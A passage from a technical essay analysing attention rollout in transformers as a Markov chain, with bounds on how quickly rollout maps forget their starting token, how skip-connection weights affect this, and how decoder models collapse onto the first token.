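where π_min is the smallest entry of π.

With 197 tokens, a uniform π and |λ2| = 0.75, κ first falls below 0.05 between steps 11 and 19. If the least attended token has a stationary share of one in a million, the upper bound rises to 34 steps. Attention sinks loosen this bound because they leave many tokens with tiny shares.

A softmax attention chain is reversible if token i's score for token j always equals j's score for i. Transformers compute these scores from separate query and key vectors, so in general the scores aren't symmetric and the chain isn't reversible.

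### Chains that are not reversible

Consider the attention matrix

A = [[1/2, 1/2, 0], [1/6, 1/6, 2/3], [1/3, 1/3, 1/3]].

Its columns also sum to one, so its stationary distribution is uniform. The chain is not reversible, because a walk can step from token 3 to token 1 but not from token 1 to token 3. Its second eigenvalue is 0, which gives a spectral gap of 1, the largest possible. Yet κ(A) = 2/3, because the first two rows are still far apart. The dependence on the starting token disappears only at the second step, when every entry of A² is 1/3.

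For a repeated matrix, the second eigenvalue gives the right rate in the long run, but a model has only a dozen or two layers. The rollout factor ½I + ½A has second eigenvalue 1/2, which would put κ at about 2⁻¹² ≈ 0.0002 after 12 layers. The exact value after t layers is (2t/3)/2ᵗ for t ≥ 3, which is 0.0020 at t = 12, eight times as large.

*Singular values* avoid this problem. The second singular value, σ2, is the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the length of a difference in any direction, whereas eigenvalues describe only the directions that the matrix maps to themselves. σ2² is the second eigenvalue of P*P, where P* is the chain run backwards in time, with entries π_j P_ji/π_i. P*P is reversible even if P is not. For A, σ2² is 1/3, so σ2 is 0.58 although λ2 is 0.

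*Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains* (2023) traces this approach to Fill, who used the gap of P*P to bound mixing times from above. The method does badly if a difference survives the first step almost intact and vanishes on later ones. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, therefore looks at several steps together and defines the pseudo-spectral gap,

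γ_ps = max over k ≥ 1 of (the spectral gap of (P*)ᵏPᵏ) / k.

For A, one step gives 2/3, two steps give 1/2, and longer runs give at most 1/3. Hence γ_ps = 2/3, while the ordinary gap is 1. The pseudo-spectral gap gives upper and lower bounds on the mixing time, although *Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains* notes that they usually don't match.

Paulin also defines a mixing time for chains whose transition matrix changes from step to step. It is the smallest t for which any two walks that begin at the same step have nearly the same distribution t steps later, whichever step that is. This is stricter than the mixing depth used here, because every run of t consecutive layers has to mix, not just those nearest the input.

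### Why the gaps of different layers do not combine

Let a second layer have the attention matrix

B = [[1/2, 1/6, 1/3], [1/2, 1/6, 1/3], [0, 2/3, 1/3]],

which is A transposed. Its second eigenvalue is also 0 and its square is also uniform. Judging by the gaps, we would expect any stack of these two layers to forget its start almost at once. However,

AB = [[1/2, 1/6, 1/3], [1/6, 1/2, 1/3], [1/3, 1/3, 1/3]]

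has second eigenvalue 1/3, and the first two rows of (AB)ᵏ are still 3⁻ᵏ apart.

Two walks that start at tokens 1 and 2 show why. After a step with A, the walk from token 2 is at token 3 with probability 2/3, and the walk from token 1 is never there. A walk that is not at token 3 is equally likely to be at token 1 or token 2. Row 3 of A is the average of rows 1 and 2, so a second step with A would erase the difference between the walks. In B, rows 1 and 2 are identical and row 3 is different. A step with B instead turns the difference back into one between tokens 1 and 2, at a third of its original size. The next step with A then acts on the same kind of difference as the first one did.

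The contraction coefficients give the right rate. Since κ(A) = 2/3 and κ(B) = 1/2, the product rule bounds κ(AB) by 1/3, which is its exact value. The second singular values also give the right rate, because each matrix has σ2² = 1/3 and so their product is 1/3.

Skip connections weaken the effect but do not remove it. The table shows 12 layers of standard rollout, with factors ½I + ½A and ½I + ½B.

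| Attention in the 12 layers | True κ(R) | Second eigenvalues multiplied | Bound from singular values | Bound from κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in every layer | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0091 | 0.0077 |
| A and B alternating | 0.0079 | 0.0002 | 0.0091 | 0.016 |

In the alternating stack, the eigenvalue estimate of κ(R) is too small by a factor of 32. Both valid bounds are within a factor of five of the true value.

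The bound from singular values applies here because A and B share a stationary distribution, so we can measure lengths the same way in both layers. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2011), in *Merging for inhomogeneous finite Markov chains, part II*, point to earlier work on this case. Attention layers generally have different stationary distributions. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga's 2010 paper handles this by measuring lengths relative to the walk's own distribution at each step. The resulting bound is most useful if that distribution stays within a constant factor of a fixed one, a condition that they say is hard to prove and that the coefficient κ does not require.

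A large |λ2(R)| for the finished rollout matrix R shows that R still depends on the starting point, because |λ2(R)| ≤ κ(R). But a small value is inconclusive, so computing this second eigenvalue doesn't solve the problem either. For example, A has λ2 = 0, but two of its rows are 2/3 apart.

*Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva, 2023) confuses eigenvalues with singular values. It tracks the spectral gap of each layer during the training of a small RoBERTa with one head per layer. The gap shrank in most layers, so the trained matrices in those layers, if applied repeatedly, would eventually forget their starting point more slowly than the untrained ones. The paper interprets the gap with a theorem that λ2² equals the variance of the matrix along the direction in which its rows vary most. The matrix A is a counterexample, because its rows vary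 although λ2 = 0. That variance depends instead on a singular value of the matrix after the average row is subtracted from each row. The error doesn't affect the measurements of the gap, but a large gap doesn't show that the rows of an attention matrix are alike.

### Multi-bounce attention and TokenRank

Erel and colleagues work in the textbook case, with one attention matrix at a time, and apply it to image models. In multi-bounce attention, a walk starts at a chosen token and takes n steps with the same matrix. One step gives the token's ordinary attention row. The second step adds indirect attention. For example, the token may attend to a whisker, which attends to the rest of the cat.

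They observe that tokens from similar regions of an image attend mostly to one another and form metastable groups, in which a walk stays for a long time before leaving. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to the reasoning steps of language models. It requires that the pseudo-spectral gap inside each group stay above a fixed positive number, so that the walk mixes quickly there, and that the probability of moving between groups be small.

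For example, let four tokens form two pairs, and let each token give 95% of its attention to its own pair and 5% to the other, split evenly within each pair. After one step, the distribution no longer depends on which member of the pair the walk started from. Its dependence on the starting pair lasts longer, because the second eigenvalue is 0.9. That dependence shrinks as 0.9ⁿ and takes 29 steps to fall below 0.05. In between, the map covers the whole pair and little else, which is the desired result when outlining an object.

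Erel and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet images with known object outlines. They added noise to each image and passed it through FLUX-Schnell, an image generator. Then they ran walks in both directions from the text token that named the object, to find the image tokens it attends to and those that attend to it. The table gives the percentage of pixels classified correctly, followed by mean average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for the outline.

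| Steps | Tokens the word attends to | Tokens that attend to the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 / 82.6 | 80.6 / 87.2 |
| 2 | 83.7 / 93.7 | 84.1 / 94.3 |
| 3 | 82.9 / 94.0 | 79.3 / 89.8 |

The second step helps a lot in both directions. A third step adds almost nothing in one direction and loses most of the improvement in the other, where the walk begins to settle on hubs that mostly belong to the background. Concept Attention, the best previous method, scored 83.1 and 90.5 with the same generator. It was slightly better on a third measure, the overlap between predicted and true outlines (71.0 against 70.2).

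They also use λ2 to weight each head. They reason that a head with a large λ2 has detected some structure, because randomly generated transition matrices have very small second eigenvalues. In one head of the vision model DINOv1, λ2 was 0.44 for a real photograph and 0.16 for an image of random pixels. But weighting the heads by λ2 made little difference to the outlines, with 84.1% accuracy compared with 84.0% for a plain average.

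Letting the number of steps grow without limit gives the stationary distribution, which Erel and colleagues call TokenRank. They compute it the way Google's PageRank ranks web pages, adding a small chance of jumping to a random token so that there is exactly one stationary distribution. They consider it a better measure of a token's global importance than the total attention the token receives. Unlike that total, TokenRank gives more weight to attention from tokens that themselves receive a lot of attention.

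In one experiment they trained a linear classifier to recognise ten kinds of object from the attention maps alone. TokenRank maps gave an accuracy of 77.5% for DINOv1, 93.3% for DINOv2 and 76.1% for CLIP, an image model trained with captions. Column sums, which correspond to a single step from a uniform start, gave 75.5%, 91.3% and 75.8% for the same three models. In a second experiment they masked the highest-ranked tokens in the first half of a model's layers and measured how quickly its accuracy fell on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, and a lower area means the ranking found more important tokens.

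| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Class token's attention | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Column sums | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank scores best in every column of the table, but its lead over column sums is usually small. Erel and colleagues did not mask the class token, because it ranked first in almost every head and removing it ruined accuracy.

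They also used TokenRank to choose which regions an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, should concentrate on. TokenRank improved an existing guidance method, lowering the Fréchet distance between generated and real images from 52.5 to 50.1. The distance was 45.8 without guidance, so both guided versions were worse on this measure, although guidance improved another common quality score.

These results support the stationary distribution as a summary of one attention matrix. The model applies each matrix only once, so the chain's further steps don't correspond to anything it computes, and Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention implements only direct influence. They want a ranking that doesn't depend on the starting token, so losing the starting point is an advantage for TokenRank. But a rollout map is supposed to explain a particular output, and the same convergence removes the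 information the user asked for.

### Untrained models and long contexts

The spectral gap of an untrained attention layer, whose weights are random, widens as the input gets longer. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) conclude that the attention matrix of one head with T input tokens has a second singular value of about 2σ/√T for large T, and that |λ2| is no larger. Here σ is the standard deviation of the exponentiated attention scores, divided by their mean. With random weights, each row of the matrix is a uniform distribution plus noise, and the noise in different rows mostly cancels when the matrix acts on a vector.

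The theorem assumes that the token vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. It also assumes that each head's query and key vectors have more than 16 dimensions. The proof treats all the exponentiated scores as independent, although scores in the same row are dependent because they share a query vector. The result therefore holds for random matrices with independent scores but is only an approximation for attention. In simulations with untrained RoBERTa and TinyBERT models on real text, a large gap still appeared even though the token vectors were far from perpendicular.

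A single layer can have a wide gap and still produce rows that depend strongly on the starting token. If the scores were independent standard normal numbers, the second singular value would be about 0.12 with 512 tokens and 0.03 with 8,192, but the total-variation distance between two typical rows would stay at about 0.52 regardless of the number of tokens. Each row has its own random peaks, and adding tokens only spreads the same total difference over more columns.

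The second attention step removes the disagreement because it averages over many such rows. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the product of p independent random attention matrices differs from the uniform matrix by at most a constant times T^(−p/2), measured by the largest singular value of the difference. Each row of the product is therefore within a total-variation distance of a constant times T^((1−p)/2) from the uniform distribution. This bound doesn't shrink with T for one layer, but falls as 1/√T for two and 1/T for three.

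In a 12-layer rollout with α = 1/2, 13 of every 4,096 walks take fewer than two attention steps. With a long context, the other 99.7% end almost uniformly over the input, wherever they began. The rollout maps of an untrained model should therefore be nearly uniform for every output token and every input. κ(R) should be at most about 0.003 plus a term that vanishes as the context grows. Longer contexts cannot reduce κ(R) much below 2^(−L) for L layers, because a fraction 2^(−L) of the walks never leave their starting token.

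This calculation assumes that the layers are independent, but in a real model each layer's attention depends on the output of the layers below. Nait Saada and colleagues examined the actual matrices in a deep untrained stack with 200 tokens and found additional large eigenvalues in the deeper layers. The single-layer theory does not predict these eigenvalues, but the attention still converged to uniform. To remove the gap, they propose subtracting 1/T from every entry of each attention matrix. The new matrix has negative entries and rows that sum to zero, so it no longer defines a random walk.

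### Several heads

Rollout averages the heads of each layer, and spectral gaps are no more reliable for averages than for products. A and B each have λ2 = 0, but if they are two heads of one layer, their average has a second eigenvalue of modulus 0.29. The κ of an average never exceeds the mean κ of the matrices averaged, and this holds for heads as well as for inputs, as Rola notes. Here the average has κ = 1/3, and the mean of κ for A and B is 7/12.

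*Beyond Parallelism* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2025) bounds the mixing time of several heads together in decoder models. Attention matrices in these models are triangular, and their eigenvalues can be a poor guide to mixing, so the proof counts forward moves instead. The walk follows information from earlier tokens to later ones, the opposite direction to rollout, and stays at the last token once it gets there. Suppose that under head h every step moves the walk forward with probability at least p_h, and that the combined chain picks heads with fixed weights. It then moves forward with probability at least p, the weighted average of the p_h. With n tokens, N = n − 1 forward moves are enough to reach the end. After 2N/p steps we expect at least 2N forward moves, and the probability of fewer than N is at most e^(−pN). The mixing time is therefore at most about 2N/p.

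With 100 tokens and p = 1/2, the bound is 396 steps. It can be extremely loose, because it counts each forward move as only one position, while attention can jump across the whole text. The paper also gives 2N divided by the largest p_h as a lower bound on the mixing time, but this cannot hold in general, because the chain would mix in one step if the walk moved from every token straight to the last position.

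The bound also doesn't guarantee that several heads mix faster than the best one alone, since p can't exceed the largest p_h. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde argues that more heads make it more likely that at least one is fast, and that training could give that head more weight. The paper tests this on four-layer decoders with 1, 4, 8 or 16 heads and the same number of parameters, trained to copy sequences of 100 random tokens or shift them by one place. It simulates walks through each layer's attention, stopping them after 100 steps, and reports the average time to reach the last token.

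On the copying task, the average in the second layer fell from 78 steps with one head to 3.7 with four. In the last layer, it fell from 74 steps with one head to 7.8 with four and 3.7 with eight. On the shifting task, the first three layers were also much faster with eight heads than with one, but the last layer took 43 steps with one head and 42 with sixteen. These figures are averages over starting positions, whereas a mixing time depends on the worst starting position.

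The counting argument still works when the matrix changes between steps, so it would also cover a rollout walk that moves back towards the first token through different layers. But with α = 1/2, such a walk moves with probability at most 1/2 per layer, so for 100 tokens the bound guarantees nothing about models with fewer than 396 layers.

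## Setting the weight of the skip connection

Standard attention rollout gives the skip connection a weight of one half in every layer of every model. This weight largely determines how fast a rollout forgets its starting point, and measurements on trained models suggest that it should often be much higher.

### When all tokens attend alike

The effect of α is easiest to see when attention has no memory of its own. Suppose every row of every attention matrix equals the same distribution v, so that A = 1vᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. A walk that takes even one attention step then lands on a token drawn from v, wherever it came from, and only the skip connection can preserve the start. Since the entries of v sum to one, A² = A. Multiplying L rollout factors therefore gives exactly

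R = (1 − α)^L I + (1 − (1 − α)^L) 1vᵀ.

The first term accounts for the walks that never take an attention step. The rows of R differ only in this term, so κ(R) = (1 − α)^L.

| α | κ(R) after 12 layers | κ(R) after 24 layers | Layers until κ(R) is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 149 |

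The attention is the same throughout the table, yet the mixing depth ranges from 5 layers to 149.

If each layer ℓ has its own common row v_ℓ, κ(R) is still (1 − α)^L. The shared part of the map is then a mixture of these rows, where v_ℓ has weight α(1 − α)^(ℓ−1), counting layers from the input. This weight is the probability that the walk takes its last attention step at layer ℓ. At α = 1/2, the four layers nearest the input supply 94% of the map, however many layers lie above them. At α = 0.1, in a 12-layer model, those four supply 34%, the other eight 37%, and 28% stays on the starting token. So a smaller α also makes the map depend more on the later layers.

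Giving the skip connection more weight doesn't make the maps more useful for telling outputs apart, at least in this example. Each map depends on its starting token only through the share of weight that stays on that token. With α = 0.02 and 24 layers, the class token's map puts at least 62% of its weight on the class token itself, which represents no part of the image. Without that share, every token has the same map v, at any α and any depth.

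The same check works for a real model. One can subtract (1 − α)^L from each diagonal entry of R, rescale the rows to sum to one, and compute κ of the result. This value measures how much the outcome of the attention steps themselves still depends on the starting point.

### The least that one layer can keep

When there are many tokens, no attention matrix can erase the starting point in a single layer much better than one with identical rows. Biccari and colleagues prove that, at α = 1/2, κ is at least (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)) for N tokens, which is 0 for two tokens, 1/3 for four and 0.497 for 197.

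Their proof bounds the overlap of rows i and k. In column i, row i already holds at least 1/2 from the skip connection, so the two rows share only what token k sends there, which is ½A_ki. In column k they share ½A_ik. In every other column they share at most the average of their two entries. Adding these up gives

overlap ≤ ½ + ¼(A_ik + A_ki − A_ii − A_kk).

The overlap can exceed one half only if the two tokens attend to each other more than to themselves. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so it cannot attend strongly to all the others. Averaged over all pairs, the bracket is at most 2/(N − 1). Some pair therefore has an overlap of at most N/(2(N − 1)), so κ is at least 1 − N/(2(N − 1)).

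The same steps give κ ≥ 1 − αN/(N − 1) for other mixing weights α. If this bound is not negative, a factor reaches it when each token spreads its attention evenly over all the others and gives none to itself. With hundreds of tokens, the bound is almost 1 − α, the value of κ when all rows of the attention matrix are identical.

The limit applies to one layer at a time. We can't multiply it across layers to get a lower limit for R, because the κ of a product can be smaller than the product of the κ values, as in the earlier example with four tokens.

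### Age prediction with 3 to 20 layers

The most detailed measurements at different depths come from the age-prediction models of Biccari and colleagues. Their data cover 15,931 people, with 12,744 for training, 1,593 for validation and 1,594 for testing. They dropped one variable from each strongly correlated pair, which reduced the original 75 variables to 72. Each variable is a token, and the model predicts age from the average of all tokens' final vectors rather than from a class token.

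The table compares κ of the study's averaged rollout matrices, at all nine depths, with 2^−L, the value that α = 1/2 alone would produce if all attention rows were identical. The last two columns are calculations, not measurements from the study.

| Layers | Mean κ | 2^−L | Mean κ divided by 2^−L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 1.5 |
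| 9 | 0.0029 | 0.0020 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 |
| 13 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 |
| 15 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 |
| 17 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 |

Between 3 and 20 layers, κ fell by a factor of about 113,000. The constant 1/2 alone would reduce it by a factor of 2^17, or about 131,000, so the fall is weak evidence of what these models learned. Their mean error stayed between 5.9 and 6.0 years at every depth.

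Averaging over people probably makes the match look closer than it is for individual maps. The walks that take no attention step contribute 2^−L times the identity to every person's rollout matrix, so averaging does not change this part. The differences that attention creates between rows can vary from person to person, and where they do, averaging partly cancels them. This pulls the κ of the average towards 2^−L, even if many individual maps have a higher κ.

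Measuring κ in an untrained model would be a useful control. Biccari and colleagues compared trained and untrained models by their common rows and feature rankings, but not by κ. They found the same rapid fall in κ on a second dataset, which had 18 variables and records generated by ChatGPT.

Rollout forgets its starting point far more slowly in image models at the same α. In the two 12-layer DINOv2 models that Rola measured, κ of the averaged rollout was more than 300 times 2^−12. Each layer multiplied κ by about 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the age-prediction models. The skip connection has the same weight in both, so the difference must come from the attention matrices. The rows of a DINOv2 attention matrix differ enough that an attention step preserves much of the information about the starting point.

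### Two bounds for any mixing weight

Both influences, α and the attention itself, appear in a single upper bound. Let layer ℓ have mixing weight α_ℓ. We can write the earlier bound on κ of one rollout factor as 1 − α_ℓ(1 − κ(A_ℓ)). Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the product rule gives

κ(R) ≤ exp(−Σ α_ℓ(1 − κ(A_ℓ))),

where the sum runs over all layers. The bound falls below 0.05 once the sum exceeds ln 20, or about 3.0. If κ(A) = 0.5 in every layer, each layer adds 0.25 to the sum at α = 1/2, and 12 layers are enough. At α = 0.2 each layer adds only 0.1, so it takes 30. The exponential form is slightly weaker than the product from which it comes, but it shows that the layers' contributions simply add up. Halving α has the same effect on the bound as halving 1 − κ(A).

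A small α also guarantees that the rollout remembers its start. Let p be the product of all the (1 − α_ℓ), which is the probability that a walk takes no attention step. A walk from token i ends on i with probability at least p. A walk from another token k ends on k with probability at least p, so it ends on i with probability at most 1 − p. The two maps therefore differ by at least p − (1 − p) in the share they give to token i, and if p exceeds 1/2,

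κ(R) ≥ 2p − 1.

For α = 0.02 and 24 layers, p = 0.62 and κ(R) is at least 0.23, whatever the tokens attend to. The same lower bound applies to every pair of tokens, not only the most distant pair. It stays positive for up to 34 layers with α = 0.02 and up to six with α = 0.1. With α = 1/2, it is zero after one layer.

The guarantee holds for more layers when tokens attend to themselves. If every token gives at least a share a of its attention to itself, we can replace 1 − α with 1 − α(1 − a) in the product. With α = 0.1 and a = 0.4, each layer's factor rises from 0.90 to 0.94, and the guarantee holds for 11 layers.

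When p is 1/2 or less, this argument is inconclusive about whether the start is lost, as the upper bound is when the sum is small. When p is larger, the memory it guarantees is weight on the starting token itself, as in the example with identical rows.

### Measuring α from the size of updates

A user can choose any α for a rollout, but the strength of the skip connection is a property of the trained model and affects how it behaves. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) proves that a suitable multiplier on the skip connection, together with layer normalisation, prevents the tokens' representations from becoming too similar over any finite number of layers. Without the skip connection, they become similar exponentially fast. It therefore makes sense to measure α instead of assuming it.

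The simplest method compares two sizes at each layer: the size of the vectors on the skip connection, called the stream, and the size of the update that attention adds to them. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, define

α = ‖update‖ / (‖stream‖ + ‖update‖),

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Equal sizes give the standard value of 1/2, while an update one fifth the size of the stream gives 1/6. In most of the five decoder language models they measured, α fell with depth.

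*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) reported updates of about that size, averaging 20% of the stream, in a 36-layer image model. If every layer had α = 1/6 and identical attention rows, κ(R) would be 0.0014 after 36 layers. At α = 1/2, it would be about 10⁻¹¹.

This image model uses LayerScale, which multiplies each coordinate of an update by a separate learned number before adding the update to the stream. Touvron and colleagues introduced it to make deep image models easier to train. The multipliers start at 0.1 in models with up to 18 layers and at one millionth in models with more than 24. *ViT-5* (2026) describes LayerScale as a default in many modern image models, including DINOv3, but notes that few language models use it. Rola mentions LayerScale as a reason the actual weight in DINOv2 is not 1/2.

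We can't determine α from the multipliers alone. Touvron and colleagues point out that one can fold them into the preceding weight matrix without changing what the model computes. A small multiplier can have the same effect as a large one if the matrix before it is larger, so we have to measure the update after the scaling. Even then, a single α averages over the channels, and attention may change one channel almost completely and another barely at all.

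A single α per layer also hides differences between tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared the sizes of the stream and the updates added to it in ViT-B/16, an image classifier. In the first half of the network, the class token's vector came mainly through the skip connection, while the patches received relatively large updates. In the second half, the patches' vectors came mainly through the skip connection. A rollout walk that starts at the class token should therefore tend to leave it in the upper layers and move between patches mostly in the lower ones, a pattern that rollout misses when all tokens share the same α.

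The balance can change with model size too. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that the final image representation in small DINOv2 models closely reflects the patches that the class token attends to in the last layer. In large models this link breaks down, partly because of the class token's skip connection.

We can give each token its own α and still have a Markov chain, because each row of the factor still sums to one. The upper bound still holds if we use the smallest α in each layer, and the bound that guarantees memory still holds if we use the largest.

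The ratio of sizes does not reflect the direction of the update. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured both size and direction in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The relative size of the updates dropped sharply near the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The direction changed at about the same depth. Updates in much of the first half pointed partly against the stream, erasing existing content, while those in the second half tended to strengthen it. An update of the same size as the stream that points exactly along it gives α = 1/2, although it only makes the vector longer. An update that points against the stream removes part of the old vector, and the ratio then understates the change.

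Csordás and colleagues also give a reason to expect updates to be smaller relative to the stream in later layers. Each part of a layer reads a normalised version of the stream, so at the start of training all the updates have about the same expected size. The stream grows with every addition, so each new update is smaller in comparison. Training could compensate with larger weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. If α is largest near the input, the product R_k of the lowest k factors loses its dependence on the starting point in fewer layers than the average α would suggest.

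### Including value vectors and normalisation

A measured α corrects the balance between attention and the skip connection but does not change the attention matrix. The matrix contains only weights, and the value and output projections make some tokens' vectors much smaller than others. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the size of each transformed vector after multiplying it by its attention weight.

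*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to the skip connection and layer normalisation. Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each channel by a learned number. Once we know the standard deviation for a given input, we can apply these steps to each token's contribution separately, and the results add up to the actual output, apart from a constant. One part of the output comes from the token itself, through the skip connection and its attention to itself, and the other comes from the other tokens. The mixing ratio is the size of the second part divided by the sum of both sizes.

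They computed this ratio on 992 passages from Wikipedia for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to fill in hidden words. The table compares the ratio with simpler estimates.

| What the estimate includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and skip connection, with α = 1/2 | 48.6% | 47.9% |
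| Attention weights, value vectors and skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A rollout walk leaves its token with probability α(1 − A_ii), and the first row gives the average of 1 − A_ii, so the ratios in the last row correspond to a mixing weight α of about 0.19 for BERT-base and 0.17 for RoBERTa-base. Both models have 12 layers, so with identical attention rows, κ(R) would be about 0.08 and 0.11, respectively, instead of 0.0002.

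Individual ratios vary widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% for a single token in a single layer of BERT-base. They were generally higher in the early layers than in the late ones, except for hidden words, which had ratios of 19–30% in the middle and late layers, where the model has to predict the missing word from its context. The average was 37% in BERT-tiny, which has few layers, and 15% in BERT-large. Deeper models in this family thus mix less per layer, which partly offsets their larger number of layers, and a fixed α of 1/2 does not account for this.

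Kobayashi and colleagues trace the low ratios to three causes. In the larger models, the value and output projections shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Much of the attention weight also goes to tokens whose transformed vectors are small. The learned multipliers in the normalisation step reduce attention's contribution further.

The second cause is especially important for attention sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, explains that attention to tokens with small value vectors leaves a representation almost unchanged. A model can thus use a sink to avoid mixing. But standard rollout counts the same attention as a large contribution from the sink.

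For example, suppose two tokens each give 90% of their attention to a sink and the remaining 10% to different words. Their raw attention rows are only 0.10 apart. If the sink's transformed vector is one twentieth as long as a word's, the sink contributes 0.045 of a word's vector length and the word contributes 0.10. The sink's share is then 31%, and the reweighted rows are 0.69 apart. The whole update is also small, at most 0.145 of a word's vector length. Standard rollout therefore speeds up forgetting through two errors, giving attention too large an α and using attention rows that are too similar. Measuring α from the size of the update corrects only the first error.

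Norm-based weights ignore cancellation, so two tokens that contribute large vectors in opposite directions both count as important even if the vectors add up to almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward network, which has its own skip connection. This network doesn't move information between tokens, but it can amplify or suppress what attention brought in, so other tokens' true share of a layer's output may be higher or lower than the measured share.

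## Decoder models, where tokens see only earlier tokens

Decoders generate text one token at a time, using a causal mask that stops each token from attending to later ones. Under this mask, a rollout that no longer depends on its starting token always puts all its weight on the first token. This is an extreme form of the bias toward early tokens that Abnar and Zuidema warned of.

### The first token absorbs the walk

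In a decoder's attention matrix A, every entry above the diagonal is zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so row 1 of A is (1, 0, …, 0), and so is row 1 of every rollout factor and of R. The walk from the output to the input can stay at the same token or move to an earlier one. Token 1 is therefore an absorbing state, which the walk cannot leave once it arrives. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the same fact from the input upwards, explaining that every token attends to the first one, which therefore influences every representation.

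The contraction coefficient now has a simple form:

κ(R) = 1 − min over i of R_i1.

Row 1 has all its weight on token 1, so its overlap with row i is R_i1 and its distance from row i is 1 − R_i1. Any two rows share at least the smaller of their two weights on token 1, so no two rows can be further apart than the largest of these distances. So κ(R) falls below 0.05, meaning the maps barely depend on which output token they start from, exactly when every output token's map has more than 95% of its weight on the first token.

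In decoder models, the common row is (1, 0, …, 0) for every text and every set of model weights, whereas in the models of the earlier sections it could have any shape and could differ between inputs. In the limit, the map therefore no longer depends on the starting point, the later layers or the input.

The formula also applies to a single layer. If s is the smallest share of attention that any token gives to token 1, then κ(A) = 1 − s, and the rollout factor has κ = 1 − αs. This equals the layer bound (1 − α) + ακ(A), so the bound is always exact in a decoder. The condition Rola tested in encoders holds automatically for token 1 and the token that attends to it least.

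One of the two most distant rows always belongs to token 1, whose map is not needed. If every later token attended only to token 2, κ would be 1 even though those later tokens all had identical maps. Softmax rules out this extreme case, but a strong sink at the second position would still bring κ close to 1. It is therefore better to compare only the rows of interest, as with image patches.

### Uniform attention over 1,024 tokens

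Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, so that A_ij = 1/i for j ≤ i. Chowdhury notes in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) that untrained decoders come close to this pattern because random queries and keys give scores near zero.

Let T_n be the average number of layers that a walk from token n needs to reach token 1 when α = 1. The first step lands on each of the n tokens with equal probability, so

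T_n = 1 + (T_1 + … + T_n)/n, with T_1 = 0.

This gives T_2 = 2. For larger n, we multiply the equation by n and subtract the corresponding equation for n − 1, which leaves T_n = T_(n−1) + 1/(n − 1). With a smaller α, each attention step takes 1/α layers on average, so the mean is

(1 + 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))/α.

For n = 1,024 this is 8.5 layers at α = 1, 17 at α = 1/2 and 85 at α = 0.1. The sum grows logarithmically with the length of the text, so doubling the length adds about 0.7 attention steps.

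The last token's map is the slowest to collapse onto token 1, so κ(R) is the share of that map still on other tokens. The table gives this share for 1,024 tokens, along with the second-largest eigenvalue of R.

| Layers | κ(R), α = 1 | Eigenvalue, α = 1 | κ(R), α = 1/2 | Eigenvalue, α = 1/2 | κ(R), α = 0.1 | Eigenvalue, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.099 | 0.0002 | 0.71 | 0.032 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
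| 24 | 0.00006 | 0.00000006 | 0.15 | 0.0010 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 48 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0007 | 0.000001 | 0.81 | 0.085 |

In a 24-layer model of this kind, standard rollout puts 85% of the last token's map on the first token, while rollout with α = 0.1 puts only 4% there. Forgetting takes longer here than with identical attention rows, where κ was 0.0002 after 12 layers at α = 1/2. An attention step from a late token only halves the walk's position on average, so the walk takes several steps to reach the first token.

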